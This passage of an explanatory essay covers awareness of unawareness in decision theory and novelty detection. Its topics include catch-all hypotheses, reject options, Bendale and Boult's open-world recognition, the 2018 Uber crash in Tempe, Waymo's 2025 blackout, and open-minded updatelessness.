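The old medicine has an expected utility of 0.6. The new one has 0.7 + 0.1 × u, where u is the utility of x, so it is the better choice if u is above −1. For a patient who fears the unknown and sets u at −2, the new medicine has an expected utility of 0.5, so the patient takes the old one. A patient who sets u at −0.5 takes the new one, because its expected utility is 0.65.

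The fearful patient chooses the old medicine, even though she would rather bet on the new one succeeding. If success and failure were the only possibilities, it would make no sense for her to take the medicine she thinks less likely to succeed. Karni and Vierø therefore propose this pattern of choices as a sign that a person is aware of her unawareness.

The theory requires every bet to be one that somebody could settle. A promise to deliver "something neither of us can describe" is meaningless if both medicines do what everyone expected. If an undescribed effect does occur, it becomes concrete and the promise has definite content. The theory therefore allows x as a payoff only in the five states that include it. It also gives x the same utility in all of them, so it cannot represent a patient who dreads the unknown effects of one treatment and welcomes those of another.

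Suppose the new medicine turns out to cause vivid dreams. The patient now has three consequences she can name, and x shrinks to mean "none of these three". The ratio of success to failure stays at 7 to 2, but the probability of x can move in any direction:

| | Success | Failure | Vivid dreams | Something undescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 70% | 20% | – | 10% |
| After, with less sense of ignorance | 70% | 20% | 7% | 3% |
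| After, with the same sense of ignorance | 62% | 18% | 10% | 10% |
| After, with more sense of ignorance | 54% | 16% | 10% | 20% |

Karni and Vierø use examples from history. As explorers mapped each new region, less of the Earth remained to be discovered. The discovery of DNA's structure, however, raised questions that nobody had known to ask. Their earlier theory is the special case in which x always has probability 0, so after each discovery a person expects no more.

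### Placeholder actions in games

A player in a game may be unaware of an action available to another player. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, discusses an example in which players A and B always receive the same payoff. B can stop at once, which gives each of them 4, or continue. If B continues, B believes that one move yields 3 for certain and that the others yield 5 or 0, depending on what A does. B never continues with the safe move, because stopping yields more. But only that move would give A the chance to take an action that B has never thought of. If B suspects nothing, B will not discover this action, however often they play.

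Schipper models a suspicion by adding imaginary actions, labelled "something" and "another thing", to B's picture of the game and assigning them payoffs. If the payoffs are high enough, B makes the safe move, expecting A to do "something", and so discovers the real action.

The payoffs serve the same purpose as the utility of x, and Schipper likewise offers no theory of what they should be. Unlike x, a placeholder action has a definite location in the game, so a player can investigate it. In Schipper's account, awareness of unawareness persists in a stable pattern of play only if the player decides not to investigate further.

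### What probability could "none of the above" have?

Philosophers of science have argued over a similar placeholder for hypotheses, the catch-all. Updating its probability by Bayes' rule requires a prior probability and a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true.

Suppose the vet, before she reads about the virus, reserves 0.2 for "neither infection nor poisoning", which leaves 0.48 and 0.32 for the other two. A blood test then gives a result that has a probability of 0.10 under infection and 0.05 under poisoning. The posterior probabilities depend on what she assumes about the catch-all:

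| Assumed likelihood under the catch-all | Infection | Poisoning | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 75% | 25% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 10% | 61% |
| 1 | 18% | 6% | 76% |

Some undescribed diseases might make this result certain, and others might rule it out. The likelihood of the catch-all is an average over all of them, weighted by how probable each one is. The vet cannot list these diseases, and she cannot work out from the test result which row to use.

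de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, collects the complaints that philosophers have drawn from this. Salmon wrote of the catch-all's "utter intractability" and proposed to leave its probability uncalculated. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that it has no theory behind it from which to derive either number, and suggest leaving both indefinite. Romanovskiy considers theirs the best way to include a catch-all, but finds no good argument that a rational person must always include one.

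The described hypotheses can still be compared without the numbers, because infection is three times as probable as poisoning in every row of the table. But before the vet gives a drug with serious side effects, she also needs to know whether the probability of infection is 75% or 18%, and she cannot work that out from the ratio.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all is well defined. "Everything else" means what remains of the full set of possibilities after removing the described ones, and a person with limited awareness has no access to the full set. They prefer a model in which the whole space of possibilities changes when awareness grows.

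### de Canson's defence

de Canson denies that a proposition without describable content must be impossible to judge. Someone receives a wrapped book and has only ever heard of novels and poetry collections. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think that the book is something else, without being able to say what. A physicist who knows how many past theories failed has a similar reason to doubt that the current list contains the true one.

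Ordinary hypotheses can be harder to judge than the catch-all. The recipient may have no idea whether a novel is more likely than poetry. A person with no training in physics understands two named theories no better than "some other theory". De Canson argues that if obscure propositions could not be given probabilities, neither could much of what people use probabilities for.

She also denies that the catch-all exists only to leave room for later discoveries. In orthodox Bayesianism, the probabilities must cover every possibility, so anyone who entertains "novel" and "poetry" must also entertain "neither". On this view, awareness grows by refinement. A recipient who learns about short stories splits "neither" into "short stories" and "something else", just as they might split "poetry" into verse and prose poems. If "neither" had a probability of 0.2, the recipient might assign 0.12 to short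 stories and leave 0.08 for something else, with the other probabilities unchanged.

Her examples answer the complaint about the prior better than the one about the likelihood. A record of past surprises can show how often the answer lay outside the list. To choose a row in the table, the vet would also need to know how often such cases produced this blood result. A hospital with good records might estimate that, but for a new test or a new kind of disease the likelihood would still be a guess. Refinement can also change the old ratios, as in the film example, where splitting alone changes the ratio of thriller to comedy.

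### Experiments with people

People tend to underestimate how much belongs in a catch-all category. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave participants a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the reasons a car might fail to start into branches such as the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". Participants who saw the full diagram estimated that about 8% of failures belonged under "all other problems". A second group saw the diagram with three branches removed. Based on the first group's estimates, the second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but it put only 14% there. Car mechanics were also insensitive to the missing branches.

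The participants had presumably heard of the missing causes, so they resemble the person who forgets about health when choosing a career more than they resemble Icelanders in 1904. If people allow too little for causes they would recognise at once, they may do no better with causes nobody has thought of, though the experiment did not test this.

Becker and colleagues tested reverse Bayesianism in two experiments in 2020. Participants encountered events they had not foreseen and then revised their beliefs. Their revisions did not depart systematically from the fixed ratios, although participants made well-known errors in ordinary Bayesian updating. This supports the rule as a description of how people revise their beliefs, but it does not show whether people should keep the ratios fixed when a discovery is relevant to those ratios, as in the surprise party example.

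Karni and Vierø's theories also assume that a discovery does not change a person's attitude to ordinary risks with known odds. Karni and Vierø cite two experiments from 2016 whose results appear to conflict. Ma and Schipper found no evidence against the assumption, while Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov found that exposure to an incompletely described situation did affect how people chose among risks. Ma and Schipper suggest that participants in the other experiment probably suspected more surprises were to come. Their choices may then have reflected their attitude to the unknown, which the later theory measures as the utility of x.

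## Whether a detector's flag is awareness of unawareness

A patient who worries about side effects that nobody can name seems to have something in common with a detector that flags a picture of a raccoon. Both respond to a possibility that they cannot describe. An argument that the flag is a case of awareness of unawareness would run as follows:

1. A classifier sorts the cases it may meet into a fixed list, such as {cat, dog}.
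2. A flag means that the present case is not on the list.
3. The flag carries no description of what the case is instead.
4. Awareness of unawareness is the belief that something lies outside one's list, without being able to describe it.

The definition in step 4 comes from decision theory, which applies it to people and idealised agents. The argument, the shelter examples and their numbers are constructed for comparison.

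### What a flag is evidence of

A flag means only that a novelty score has passed a threshold. Suppose 4% of the animals arriving at a shelter belong to kinds that are not on the list, and the detector flags 60% of these and 5% of cats and dogs. Out of 1,000 arrivals, it flags 24 of the 40 unlisted animals and 48 of the 960 cats and dogs. Since 24 of the 72 flags are right, a flag raises the probability that an animal is unlisted from 4% to 33%, which is too low to count as a belief that it is unlisted.

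A flag can also be right for the wrong reason. According to the familiarity hypothesis, detectors respond mainly to the absence of familiar features. If a detector flags a raccoon photographed in bad light, but would also have flagged a familiar animal such as a dog in the same light, the flag is correct by luck.

Another difficulty is that the system can represent the inputs it rejects. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) describes a decision maker as unaware of an event when the states in her own picture of the world cannot describe it. A detector for small colour photographs can represent every possible photograph of that size as a list of 3,072 numbers. It can also fully describe the event "the score is above the threshold", and anyone with the program could settle a bet on it. If the known classes are "cat" and "dog", the reject region is just a third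 class, "other", and the three together cover every input.

Karni and Vierø object to a similar shortcut in decision theory, which adds "none of the above" as one more consequence in a standard model. The model's set of states is fixed, so it cannot represent the probability of discovering something new, or how that probability changes after a discovery. A fixed reject region has the same limitation. After the detector has flagged 50 raccoons, its list of classes is still {cat, dog}, and the next raccoon is again "other". Schipper distinguishes learning, which discards possibilities, from discovery, which adds them. A flag is closer to learning, because it counts against "cat" and "dog" but adds nothing to the list.

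Steele and Stefánsson see less of a gap between a catch-all and an ordinary event. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may consider "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions and swooping magpies, and a catch-all is only more abstract than this. But the cyclist leaves out the details because she thinks they would not change her decision, whereas a person who is aware of her unawareness suspects that she is missing something relevant. A detector's flag is compatible with either attitude. If the shelter sends every unlisted animal to the same vet, "other" may be just an ordinary category.

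### Whose awareness it is

*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) separates three meanings of being aware of something: attending to it, having the concepts needed to think of it, and being able to process it. A cat–dog classifier can process a picture of a rabbit but has learned nothing about rabbits. A web-trained model whose list of labels omits "rabbit" may have learned a great deal about rabbits that the list prevents it from using. Both systems may raise the same flag, so the flag alone does not show which kind of unawareness, if any, a system has.

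The shelter's designer may know all about rabbits. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) gives an example that helps separate the two points of view. A broker knows that Amazon is about to announce a huge increase in earnings, a possibility his client is unaware of. The client knows that the broker is aware of something that he himself is not, but only the broker can say what it is.

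A designer who deliberately leaves rabbits off the list and adds a detector to catch them is like the broker, because she is aware of everything relevant. A designer who expects animals she cannot name is more like the client. Both designers may use identical detectors, so the flags cannot show whether anyone is aware of their own unawareness.

Steele and Stefánsson consider a catch-all that only the modeller has in mind, while the agent implicitly gives it a probability of zero. They leave it out of their general model because they want to describe the agent's own reasoning. By the same standard, a threshold that a designer sets by hand would be part of the designer's reasoning about the system.

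This objection has limits, since people also get beliefs from others. In another of Halpern and Rêgo's examples, a physician refers a patient to an oncologist because he knows that the oncologist is aware of things that he himself is not aware of and that could help. He may have learned this from a teacher, but the belief is still his, and he uses it to decide what to do. Likewise, how a system uses a detector's flag matters more than who put the detector there.

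### Before and after the encounter

Karni and Vierø's patient allows for unknown side effects before choosing a medicine, whereas a detector flags a raccoon only after it has arrived. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which models agents that learn how causes and effects are connected, shows why this timing matters. Its basic agent experiments to find the right causal model and abandons its beliefs when an observation contradicts them. However often this happens, the agent remains certain that its current beliefs include the true model. An "introspectively unaware" agent allows that its current beliefs may be incomplete. A detector that flags one raccoon after another without forming any expectation about the next arrival resembles the basic agent.

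The detector's threshold adds little, because its 5% false alarm rate would be the same in a world with no other animals.

The overall flag rate is more informative. If f is the share of all arrivals that the detector flags and d is the share of unlisted animals that it flags, then

share of unlisted animals = (f − 0.05) / (d − 0.05)

In the shelter example, f is 7.2% and d is 60%, so an estimated 4% of arrivals are unlisted animals. But d depends on which unlisted animals turn up. With the same flag rate, the estimate rises to 8.8% if the detector catches only 30% of them and falls to 2.3% if it catches them all. Without knowing d, we can conclude only that at least 2.3% of arrivals are unlisted, and even that assumes cats and dogs still trigger flags 5% of the time. Such an estimate still provides some of the anticipation that a single flag lacks, because it is about future arrivals.

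### Surprises among familiar things

A detector that never made a mistake about classes would still miss other kinds of surprise. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a conservationist who is thinking of releasing a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not whether it might become a pest and eat native plants. She also overlooks other options, such as a targeted chemical. (The example is a simplified version of a release in Australia in the 1920s, which did work.)

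A perfect detector trained on pictures of the moth and the cactus would accept every picture of either, because both classes are familiar. It would not flag what she has missed, which is a consequence of releasing the moth and an action she could take instead.

Missing actions are also a separate problem in the theory, and Karni and Vierø leave anticipating new actions to future work. In their framework, discovering a new consequence subdivides only the states that already involve something unknown. Discovering a new action subdivides every state, because each must now also specify what that action would lead to. A detector's flag makes a much smaller change, since it only moves one case into "other".

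### A smoke alarm, an unused reject option and some empty pens

Three constructed cases separate the properties that the argument runs together.

A signal can lack a description without indicating anything unforeseen. A smoke alarm, for example, sounds without describing what is burning, but nobody would call it aware of its unawareness, because its designers built it to detect smoke.

A classifier with an unused reject option writes "reject" to a log that nobody reads, then prints the most probable label anyway. It has a list of animals it can name and some evidence that certain animals are not on it, but removing the detector would not change any of its decisions.

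An agent that assigns animals to pens expects some flags to be correct. With 50 arrivals a week, each with a 4% chance of being unlisted, it expects two unlisted animals a week. If arrivals are independent, four spare pens are enough in 95% of weeks, so the agent keeps four empty. It does not know what these animals will need, so it chooses pens it can adapt.

| | Smoke alarm | Unused reject option | Agent with empty pens |
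|---|---|---|---|
| List that a case may fall outside | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence that a present case is not on it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expectation about future unlisted cases | No | No | Yes |
| Effect on decisions | On people's decisions | None | On its own decisions |
| Representation of its own limits | No | No | Depends on the design |

Keeping something in reserve does not by itself show awareness of unawareness. A hospital keeps beds free for influenza, which it can describe. The agent gives stronger evidence when it accepts that ordinary pens would be better if only cats and dogs could arrive, but chooses adaptable ones anyway. Those choices make sense only if it allows for something beyond the cases it can describe. This is close to the pattern Karni and Vierø use to identify awareness of unawareness.

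*MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) models an agent that sets aside effort to discover new actions. An MDP, or Markov decision process, describes an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards along the way. In this model the agent does not know all its actions, but it can always choose one called "explore". The probability of finding a new action depends on how many remain undiscovered and how many times the agent has already explored without success. The agent receives a lower reward for finding nothing than for finding something. In chess, exploring corresponds to thinking, and fruitless thought uses up time.

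*MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) reports that the discovery probability determines whether the agent can learn to act nearly optimally, and how long this takes. If one useful action remains undiscovered and each attempt has a 10% chance of finding it, the agent has about a 90% chance of success within 22 attempts. If the chance starts at 10% but halves after every failure, the agent has an 81% chance of never finding the action, however long it explores. The model's specification includes both the discovery probability and the rewards, neither of which an ordinary novelty detector provides.

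### A decision table with an unknown column

Steele and Stefánsson represent awareness of unawareness with a decision table that has an extra column headed "??". The shelter can use such a table when the detector flags an animal. Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 3/4 and "dog" 1/4, and the probability that the animal is neither is 1/3 after the flag. The probabilities of cat and dog then shrink to 1/2 and 1/6, and the shelter must decide whether to house the animal with the cats or keep it apart.

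| | Cat | Dog | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the flag | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Utility of housing it with the cats | 12 | −6 | v |
| Utility of keeping it apart | 6 | 6 | w |

Housing the animal with the cats has an expected utility of 5 + v/3, and keeping it apart has 4 + w/3. The agent should therefore keep the animal apart if w − v is greater than 3.

Without a flag, the probability that the animal is unlisted is 1.7%, and w − v would have to exceed about 85. The flag changes the right decision whenever w − v lies between these two values. It makes no difference if the animal is harmless and gets on well with cats, or if it is so dangerous that the agent should keep every new arrival apart.

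A detector can help estimate the probabilities, because its score separates the flagged animals from the others and its flag rate shows how many flags are not false alarms. The figure of 1/3 hardly depends on the assumption that the detector catches 60% of unlisted animals. At the same overall flag rate, it would be 37% if the detector caught 30% of them and 32% if it caught all.

Neither the score nor the rate determines v or w. A healthy rabbit and a rabid raccoon could have the same novelty score. Karni and Vierø similarly point out that statistical estimates of how often new species will appear neither require nor produce a utility for the new species. Even identifying the thing may not be enough to determine v or w. Schipper mentions that Röntgen did not immediately realise that the X-rays he had discovered were harmful.

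The missing numbers have to come from elsewhere, such as past experience. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a policy-maker considering whether to cool the Earth by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere. She cannot name all the possible side effects, but she may judge them bad on the whole because the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies were bad. Similarly, the shelter could check what happened when it housed unlisted animals with cats in the past.

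An observer can also infer something about an agent's utilities from a choice. If the policy-maker would go ahead given any of the outcomes she can name, but decides against it overall, she must expect the unnamed outcomes to be bad enough to outweigh the named ones. In the shelter example, if the animal could only be a cat or a dog, housing it with the cats would have the higher expected utility, 7.5 against 6. An agent that maximises expected utility and keeps a flagged animal apart must therefore have a w − v of at least 3. The unused reject option affects no choices, so an observer can't infer a utility from it.

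Grant and Quiggin's model, as Karni and Vierø describe it, does not need an exact utility for an unforeseen consequence because it treats every such consequence as either better or worse than all the ordinary ones. An action that could lead to an unfavourable surprise therefore ranks below every action that could not. This ranking does not depend on a detector's estimate of how likely a surprise is.

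### The role in choice and the stricter reading

On a functionalist reading, a state counts as awareness of unawareness because of what it does. Steele and Stefánsson take this approach to awareness in general, and doubt that anyone can make good sense of an agent's beliefs without referring to some role they play. They focus on the role of beliefs in decision making, and allow that other purposes may call for a narrower notion.

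The agent with the empty pens meets this standard, unlike the unused reject option. A flag alone therefore isn't enough, but it can contribute to awareness of unawareness if the system uses it to form expectations and act on them.

The functionalist reading may also be too permissive. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that their table with the "??" column could equally describe someone who sees no gap in her awareness. For example, a person choosing a pension might use one vague column for disasters that would affect every investment the same way. One way to tell the two apart is to offer each an investigation. The person choosing a pension would pay nothing for details of those disasters, while someone who suspects she has missed something relevant might pay to find out.

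Halpern and Rêgo's logic supports a stricter reading, in which the system must represent its own limits. In this logic, an agent explicitly knows a sentence only if the agent is aware of it and it is true in every state the agent considers possible. The investor explicitly knows the sentence "there is something the broker is aware of and I am not".

Halpern and Rêgo also show that the second requirement is easy to meet by accident. Some logics treat an agent as aware of any sentence whose basic facts it is aware of. The sentence "there is something I am unaware of" refers to no basic facts, so every agent would automatically be aware of it. They consider this unreasonable for many applications and propose a weaker condition.

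A novelty score fails the stricter test because it measures only the picture and includes no information about the system's list. The agent with the empty pens also fails if it merely follows an instruction to keep four pens free, because it then represents nothing about its own limits. To pass, it would have to represent {cat, dog} as the list it works with, conclude that some arrivals belong to kinds missing from that list, and keep the pens free for that reason.

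## Acting on a flag and revising a policy

The agent with the empty pens had decided in advance what to do with a flagged animal. Whether a plan like that makes sense depends on how many flags are correct and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### How far to believe a flag

As in the earlier FPR95 example, suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs are novel and that a detector accepts 95% of the known ones. Suppose it also catches 70% of the novel ones, which is better than most detectors do when new classes resemble old ones. It then raises 70 correct flags and 495 false alarms, so only about 12% of its 565 flags are right.

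This detector flags 70% of novel inputs and 5% of known ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that an input is novel by 14, here from 1:99 to 14:99. The factor of 14 depends on the detector and the kind of novelty involved, while the equally important starting odds depend on where the system is used.

Costs decide what to do with the result. If responding to a novel input always prevents the harm, responding pays when

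chance of novelty × cost of a miss > chance of a known input × cost of a false alarm

The last two columns of this table show how many times more than a false alarm a miss must cost before responding pays.

| Share of inputs that are novel | Flags that are right | To respond to flagged inputs | To respond to unflagged inputs too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 71 | 3,164 |
| 1% | 12% | 7.1 | 314 |
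| 10% | 61% | 0.64 | 29 |

If a needless response costs $10 and 1% of inputs are novel, the system should respond to a flag when a miss would cost more than $71, even though the flag is probably wrong. If a miss would cost more than $3,135, the system should treat every input as novel, which makes the detector useless.

The right threshold also depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do. Suppose a stricter setting flags only 1% of known inputs and 40% of novel ones. Its flags are right 29% of the time, more than twice as often as before. It avoids 396 false alarms but misses 30 more novel inputs, so it is better only if a miss does less harm than about 13 false alarms.

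### Responses that leave the list alone

A system can decline to answer when a missing answer does no harm, as when photo software leaves a picture unlabelled. A self-driving car travelling at 45 mph doesn't have that option, because carrying straight on is also a choice.

Asking a person helps if somebody is available and the situation can wait. At two minutes per flag, checking all 565 takes almost 19 hours, or 16 minutes for each novel input found.

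A system can also fall back on an action that is safe in most circumstances. For driverless cars, Arizona defines this fallback as a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. But stopping on a railway crossing is unsafe, so the system still needs some understanding of its situation.

More information can strengthen a weak flag. If a second detector had the same error rates as the first and made its errors independently, an input flagged by both would have a 66% chance of being novel. However, requiring both flags would catch only 49 of the 100 novel inputs. Detectors that use the same features also tend to fail on the same pictures, so a different sensor or a view from another angle usually helps more than a second score.

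### Turning an unknown into a class

None of these responses changes the list of classes. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, defined a system that extends its own list. It has three components, which work in this order:

1. An open-set recognition function gives each input the number of a known class or, if its novelty detector finds that no class fits, the number 0 for "unknown". Each class has its own scoring function, which has to limit open space risk.
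2. A labelling process assigns classes to the inputs marked 0. If it finds m new classes, the list grows by m.
3. An incremental learning function adds a scoring function for each new class. These must limit open space risk too, so that the extended system can still reject whatever comes next.

Bendale and Boult would ideally automate all three, but their method leaves the labelling to people. They also wanted to avoid retraining the system for each new class, which at the time took five or six days for a network with 1,000 categories. Their method represents each class by its average features, so adding a class requires only a new average. They prove that a threshold can keep open space risk as low as desired if the scores fall with distance from the training examples. At the threshold where the risk reaches zero, though, the classifier may recognise little beyond the examples it already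 has.

In the example above, people would receive 565 pictures to label. The 495 false alarms would become extra training pictures of cats and dogs. If the 70 novel pictures included 45 raccoons and 20 rabbits, the system could learn both. People would never see the 30 novel pictures that the detector missed. Those pictures probably look the most like cats and dogs, so the process would collect the fewest examples of the new classes that the system is most likely to confuse with old ones.

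### A pedestrian classified as "other"

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

The system sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", which meant unknown. It predicted each object's path from the usual goal of its class, such as driving along a lane, and from the object's earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the system disregarded the earlier positions. An "other" object had no goal either, so the system assumed it would stay where it was and did not treat it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

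| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
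| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency for the first time.

The label "other" worked much like a flag, but the system was designed on the dangerous assumption that an object with this label is standing still. The repeated changes of label suggested that no class fitted well and could have served as a second warning, but each change removed the evidence that she was moving.

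The people involved had foreseen most of the scene. "Pedestrian" was on the list, and Uber trained its human operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks. But the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing there, so its hypothesis space lacked a possibility its designers knew about.

Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The pause gave the system time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. When the pause ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual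 slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

If real emergencies are rare, most alarms will be false, so a designer has some reason to distrust alarms. But the pause made sense only if somebody else would act in the meantime. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems and are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. A flag therefore needs a policy that specifies what to assume about the unknown object, who acts, and how quickly.

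Most of Uber's later changes concerned that policy. The system now keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, can predict that a pedestrian will cross away from a crosswalk, and brakes hard even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. Uber phased out the pause. It also stopped disabling the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests. In simulations that Volvo ran with ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

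### Hundreds of cars asking at once

Stopping to ask is more cautious, but it can fail when many systems ask at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

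Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. A car that asks for confirmation waits for a remote worker to answer, which usually happens quickly. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of Waymo's cars spent some time in the affected area. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose well above normal and remote workers took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

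The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The total overstates the effect of the backlog because it includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic.

Waymo had foreseen dark traffic signals and given its cars a rule for them, but the number of requests overwhelmed the system. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

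A queue can form quickly. Suppose 800 cars each send one request an hour, each request takes a minute to answer, and 20 people are on duty. They can handle 1,200 requests an hour, more than the usual 800. If a power cut raises the rate to four requests an hour per car, 3,200 arrive each hour and the queue initially grows by about 33 cars a minute.

Twenty people would have been enough if the cars had raised flags independently, because many cars would rarely have needed help at once. The same assumption lay behind the shelter's four spare pens. A common cause such as a power cut can trigger many flags together, so a team or reserve that copes with the average number can fail when flags matter most.

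Some of the stopped robotaxis also blocked others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote workers deal with each one separately. Waymo acknowledged at a later city hearing that the surge had also slowed answers on its hotline for emergency crews, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports.

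Waymo responded by treating the requests as a group. A sudden increase in questions about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo director said that cars in such a region would not need to contact remote staff at dark lights. Hundreds of similar reports from the same part of the city are strong evidence of a power cut, even though any one of them might be mistaken. But the change also removes a human check when traffic is most disordered, so it is safe only if the cars handle dark intersections well on their own.

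### Policies chosen in advance

Waymo could revise its policy as soon as it saw the results. Sometimes an agent does better if it cannot revise its policy, because others respond to what they expect it to do. For example, a seller who can prove that she will never lower her price may get that price from a buyer who would otherwise have haggled.

An updateless agent uses its initial probabilities to choose a complete policy, with an action for every situation it might meet. It keeps to that policy even if something it has learned makes another action look better. The agent still uses evidence to tell which situation it is in, and therefore which part of the policy applies, but it doesn't use evidence to revise the policy.

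*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Demski, 2024) begins with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega pays, say, $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the $100. Paying now brings no benefit. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), so an updateless agent pays. If Omega returns a week later with the same request about the same toss, the same calculation applies, so the agent pays again.

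This works only if the agent's original list of possibilities was adequate. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), ask what should happen when an agent has committed itself and then thinks of a possibility that would have changed its choice. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and carries on. An open-minded one goes back to the beginning in its imagination:

1. It works out what probabilities it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now.
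2. It finds the best policy by those probabilities, among the policies that fit what it has already done.
3. It follows that policy from then on.

Ordinary evidence does not trigger this procedure. Learning that the coin landed tails adds no new possibility to the list, so the open-minded agent still pays Omega.

The agent first needs a new prior. As a commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* points out, Bayesian updating would leave a newly conceived possibility at a probability of 0.

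### One negotiation, with and without a flag

Macé and colleagues illustrate their proposal with Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The same payoffs fit a negotiation in which Alice and her counterpart can each hold firm or give way. Alice gets 0 if only her counterpart gives way, −1 if only she gives way, and −10 if both hold firm and the talks collapse.

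The counterpart moves first but can predict Alice's policy perfectly. An ordinary counterpart gives way if it predicts that Alice will hold firm whatever it does, and holds firm if it predicts she will back down. Alice is aware only of ordinary counterparts, so she commits to holding firm and expects to get 0. She has never thought of a stubborn counterpart, which holds firm whatever it predicts.

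The counterpart holds firm, which none of Alice's hypotheses allows for. This leads her to think of a new hypothesis, that the counterpart is stubborn. Let p be the probability she should have given this hypothesis at the start.

- Holding firm was worth −10 × p, because ordinary counterparts would have given way and stubborn ones would not.
- Giving way to a firm counterpart was worth −1, because counterparts of both kinds would have held firm.

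She should therefore give way if p is above 10%. If p is 30%, holding firm was worth −3, so she gives way. If p is 5%, it was worth −0.5, so she holds firm even though the talks will now certainly collapse. An agent that chose its action afresh after each piece of evidence would give way in both cases, and every ordinary counterpart would take advantage of it.

These are Alice's payoffs if p is above 10%:

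| | Stubborn counterpart | Ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Alice never revises her policy | −10 | 0 |
| Alice revises it when she thinks of stubborn counterparts | −1 | −1 |

If she misses the flag by dismissing the refusal as a bluff, she stays in the first row. She keeps a commitment she would never have made had she thought of stubborn counterparts, and the talks collapse. If she notices the misfit 70% of the time, like the detector at the start of this section, she averages 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−10) = −3.7 against stubborn counterparts.

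An ordinary counterpart can also trigger a flag. It predicts that Alice will back down once she thinks of stubborn counterparts, so it holds firm to make her think of them. Alice then gets −1 against a counterpart that would have backed down if she had been closed-minded.

A false flag can do similar damage without anyone intending it. Suppose the counterpart has given way, but a fault garbles its message, and Alice's software flags the text as something that no hypothesis explains. If she drops her commitment because of the flag and makes a concession, she loses an advantage she already had. Open-minded updatelessness does not allow this, because it requires a new possibility and a prior probability for it, and a flag supplies neither. If flags are right only 12% of the time, an agent that dropped its commitment at every flag would usually do so for no reason.

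### Objections and replies

A critic can object that a commitment with a way out is hardly a commitment, since opponents will learn to use the exit. Macé and colleagues accept that open-minded agents are sometimes exploitable, but reply that the calculation already includes this loss. Even if every ordinary counterpart takes advantage of Alice, backing down gives her −1, which is better than −10 × p whenever p is above 10%.

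Macé and colleagues also consider a compromise in which an agent is open-minded except where that would let others exploit it. In this negotiation, the compromise means always holding firm, which Alice now believes was the worse policy from the start. They show that no rule can always be both optimal under the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer to give up the safety.

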